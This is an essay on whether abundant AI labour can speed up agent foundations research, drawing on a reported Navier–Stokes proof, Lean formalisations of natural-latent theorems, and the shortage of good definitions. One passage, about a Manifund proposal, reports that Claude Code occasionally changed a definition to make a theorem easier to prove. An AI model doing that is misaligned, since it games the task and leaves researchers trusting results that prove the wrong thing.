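AI systems that can do mathematics make it possible to test part of the theory that a shortage of researchers has held back agent foundations. If labour was what the field lacked, cheap machine labour should speed it up, even if nobody trains or employs more researchers. AI has already greatly sped up work on precisely stated problems, but agent foundations has few of those.

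### A precisely stated problem

OpenAI showed in September 2026 how much labour is now available for such a problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, proved that it can. The agents took about 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

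At 2,000 hours to a working year, 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would put in 440 agent-years, over three times the middle estimate of 138 researcher-years for agent foundations. The agents' true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

Costs are easier to compare. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. About 43% of that text, worth $6.5 million, was for Navier–Stokes. This fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At the rate Abram Demski asked for, $6.5 million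 would pay for 45 researcher-years, or about three years of work by everyone now in agent foundations.

People had already done some of the groundwork, however. The Clay Mathematics Institute had published four exact statements, two that would show that smooth flows never break down and two that they can. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents. The successful group proved a statement in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Most experts leave that force out, but Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realised it might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already pursuing that approach with Anthropic's models, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their work. OpenAI denies having seen any of it, and the credit is in dispute.

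OpenAI's staff also steered the agents. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, or 2.5 agent-years. The staff then moved other agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and passed each group's most useful ideas to the others. The agents built on each other's results, which Nate Soares thought alignment researchers rarely manage to do. It probably helped that everyone knew exactly what would count as an answer.

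In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that another internal model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Agent foundations researchers could not supply 4,000 problems, because they have stated far fewer than that with enough precision.

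### How agent foundations researchers use AI

Demski told AFFINE's organisers that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, and that he now felt he could keep going and making progress. The organisers found Anthropic's later Fable model another large improvement for technical mathematics. These are impressions, and neither Demski nor AFFINE has measured how much faster the work goes.

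Demski has since joined Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to automate much of the theoretical research on alignment. Its new agent foundations team also includes Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, which means that much of MIRI's old team works for the same employer again. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they joined partly to try to speed up their research with AI, but "it's not clear to me how much this will help us". Their current projects include a theory of concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory.

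Lack of money is unlikely to delay this experiment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports enough funding for over 1,100 researcher-years at Demski's rate, though the grant covers the whole organisation and its computing. At launch, Resolution planned to employ 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, across several branches of alignment research.

Other researchers are using AI to check older ideas. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes in Lean a theory of programs that can read each other's source code, including a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. One purpose is to let language models search for new proofs. The closest earlier work, by Berns, formalized the cooperating programs that Mihály Bárász and colleagues had described. Lean can check every proof in such a project,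 but a person still has to judge whether the definitions describe the right thing. In the 2026 paper, everything else depends on ten definitions.

### A theorem about hidden causes

The best example of a new theorem comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell's research on how minds form concepts. Suppose two thermometers are in the same room. Once someone knows the room's temperature, one reading gives no further information about the other. Either reading alone is enough to work out the temperature, at least roughly. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden variable with both properties a natural latent, and they suspect that minds tend to build their concepts around such variables.

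A latent is deterministic if the observations fix its value exactly, and stochastic if it includes some randomness. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof meant to show that whenever an approximately natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is almost as good. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Gillen and Alfred Harwood set out to improve the proof and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours.

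In 2026 Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of getting AI models to prove the result in Lean, and one worked. For observations *X* and *Y* and any latent *V*, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that

$$I(X;Y|\Gamma)+H(\Gamma|X)+H(\Gamma|Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[I(X;Y|V)+I(V;X|Y)+I(V;Y|X)\big]$$

Each side is the sum of three errors, measured in bits. *I*(*X*;*Y*|*V*) is how much *X* still reveals about *Y* once *V* is known. *H*(Γ|*X*) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains when knowing only *X*, and *I*(*V*;*X*|*Y*) is how much *X* reveals about *V* beyond what *Y* does. For a perfect natural latent, all three errors are zero.

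Lorell's proof gave 1,771 for the constant *C*. If the errors of *V* add up to 0.01 bits, the proof guarantees only that the errors of Γ stay below about 18 bits, which is not much use. Readers soon used AI models to reduce the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and finally below 7, which brings the guarantee to below 0.07 bits. Someone else showed by computer that *C* must be above 2. Another reader, who had written out the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell's proof appeared, confirmed that the AI had proved the intended statement.

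AI labour clearly sped up agent foundations in this case. The authors' first attempt at the problem had failed, but it was solved within a month, and a few part-time volunteers then made the result far stronger. But one reader had prompted Fable for about two weeks to prove much the same thing, spent another week trying to formalise the result in Lean, and given up.

It is less clear how much the theorem helps. Lorell called his original proof unfit for human readers and hoped that a simpler one would explain why the result is true. One person who worked on the constant did not think the problem especially important compared with much else in the research on natural abstractions, but enjoyed the challenge and had used a lot of computing and little time on it. AI labour may therefore go first to problems that are already stated precisely, whether or not they are important.

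### Problems that nobody has stated

AFFINE's organisers expect this imbalance to last. Models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can grade the answer, such as programming and technical mathematics, so the organisers expect AI to keep improving fastest at work within an established framework. Agent foundations still lacks satisfactory concepts of mind, agency and values. The organisers conclude that progress will come to depend on the few people who understand the alignment problem well enough to turn it into good questions.

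The organisers have an interest in this conclusion, since AFFINE trains such people, but others with different interests agree about the present situation. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on Manifund, requested between $7,000 and $30,000 for a mathematician to put results by Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and MIRI into Lean, with AI supplying most of the proofs. The mathematician acknowledged that the field has a greater shortage of good definitions and conjectures than of proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The mathematician planned to write the definitions by hand, having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

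Resolution, which is betting on automation, wrote at its launch that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It thought AI models did not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers, who acquire it through long experience and close mentoring. But it pointed out that anyone who expects AI to match people at everything must expect it to acquire this judgement too.

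DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, raised a similar objection to the idea that people remain the bottleneck when AI makes reasoning easy. Selecting good questions and checking answers are largely reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. DeBardeleben replied that reasoning alone can't supply some things, such as a measurement nobody has made or a decision for which an institution must answer. This reply works for physics or medicine but hardly applies to agent foundations, where researchers mostly lack concepts rather than measurements.

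It is hard to tell from current evidence whether AI can supply new concepts. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran an AI system that built a network of ideas over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system was still adding concepts, but they no longer took it further from its starting point. It mostly found new connections among ideas it already had. One system's behaviour is weak evidence of what stronger models will do, but it suggests that more computing does not automatically produce a new framework.

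### Who checks the results

Scientists in other fields already report that AI has changed what limits their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also spent considerable time checking AI output and reported a shift towards safer questions.

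If AI saves agent foundations researchers as much time as the scientists reported, the field's 15.5 FTEs would gain the equivalent of nearly three more people. This estimate is rough because the scientists judged their own savings and many of the authors work for Google, which sells AI models. A backlog of laboratory experiments would not affect agent foundations, but a shift towards safer questions would, since Wentworth already thinks too many alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy.

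Checking may be a bigger difficulty. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs. The team tried it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved four open problems on its own, but most of the supposedly open problems it solved were quite elementary. One was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students. In March 2026 Feng and colleagues classed none of Aletheia's results as a major advance. They also warned that only a few experts can judge the novelty and significance of most mathematical results. That warning still applies, although the Navier–Stokes proof has since shown that AI can do much more.

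Agent foundations has fewer such experts than most of mathematics. If it received 722 manuscripts, and each took the 20 hours that Gillen and Harwood needed to find the flaw in the natural latents proof, reading them all would take about seven researcher-years, or nearly half a year's work for the entire field. Lean could remove most of the work of finding mistakes, but someone would still have to decide which theorems matter. The field could have enough people to check its proofs but far too few to assess its definitions.

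### What would count as evidence

The problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda offer a good test of the shortage explanation over the next few years. If researchers with plenty of AI labour solved several of them, for example by finding a general theory of when an agent can trust a smarter successor, that would support the explanation. If AI instead produced hundreds of new theorems about existing definitions while those problems stayed open, a lack of people to prove things was probably never the main obstacle. The field might still have lacked people who could find the right definitions. Resolution could learn something about that by hiring many more experienced theorists and giving them the same AI tools.

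A success would be hard to interpret if it came from a much more capable model. If a single agent worked out a satisfactory theory of agency in a week, that would suggest the field had lacked ability more than numbers. A success that took thousands of agents, each about as good as a competent researcher, would more strongly support the shortage explanation.

Developers can separate these possibilities with experiments that nobody could run on human researchers. They can give the same model the same open problem many times, with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, and measure how much the larger groups gain. They can also vary how long the agents work to see how far extra agents can replace serial time. The results are hard to score when the task is to find a definition. One sign of success would be separate groups reaching definitions of an agent that look different but prove equivalent, as Church's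 and Turing's definitions of a procedure did. But copies of one model share their training and many of their blind spots, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than Church's and Turing's was.
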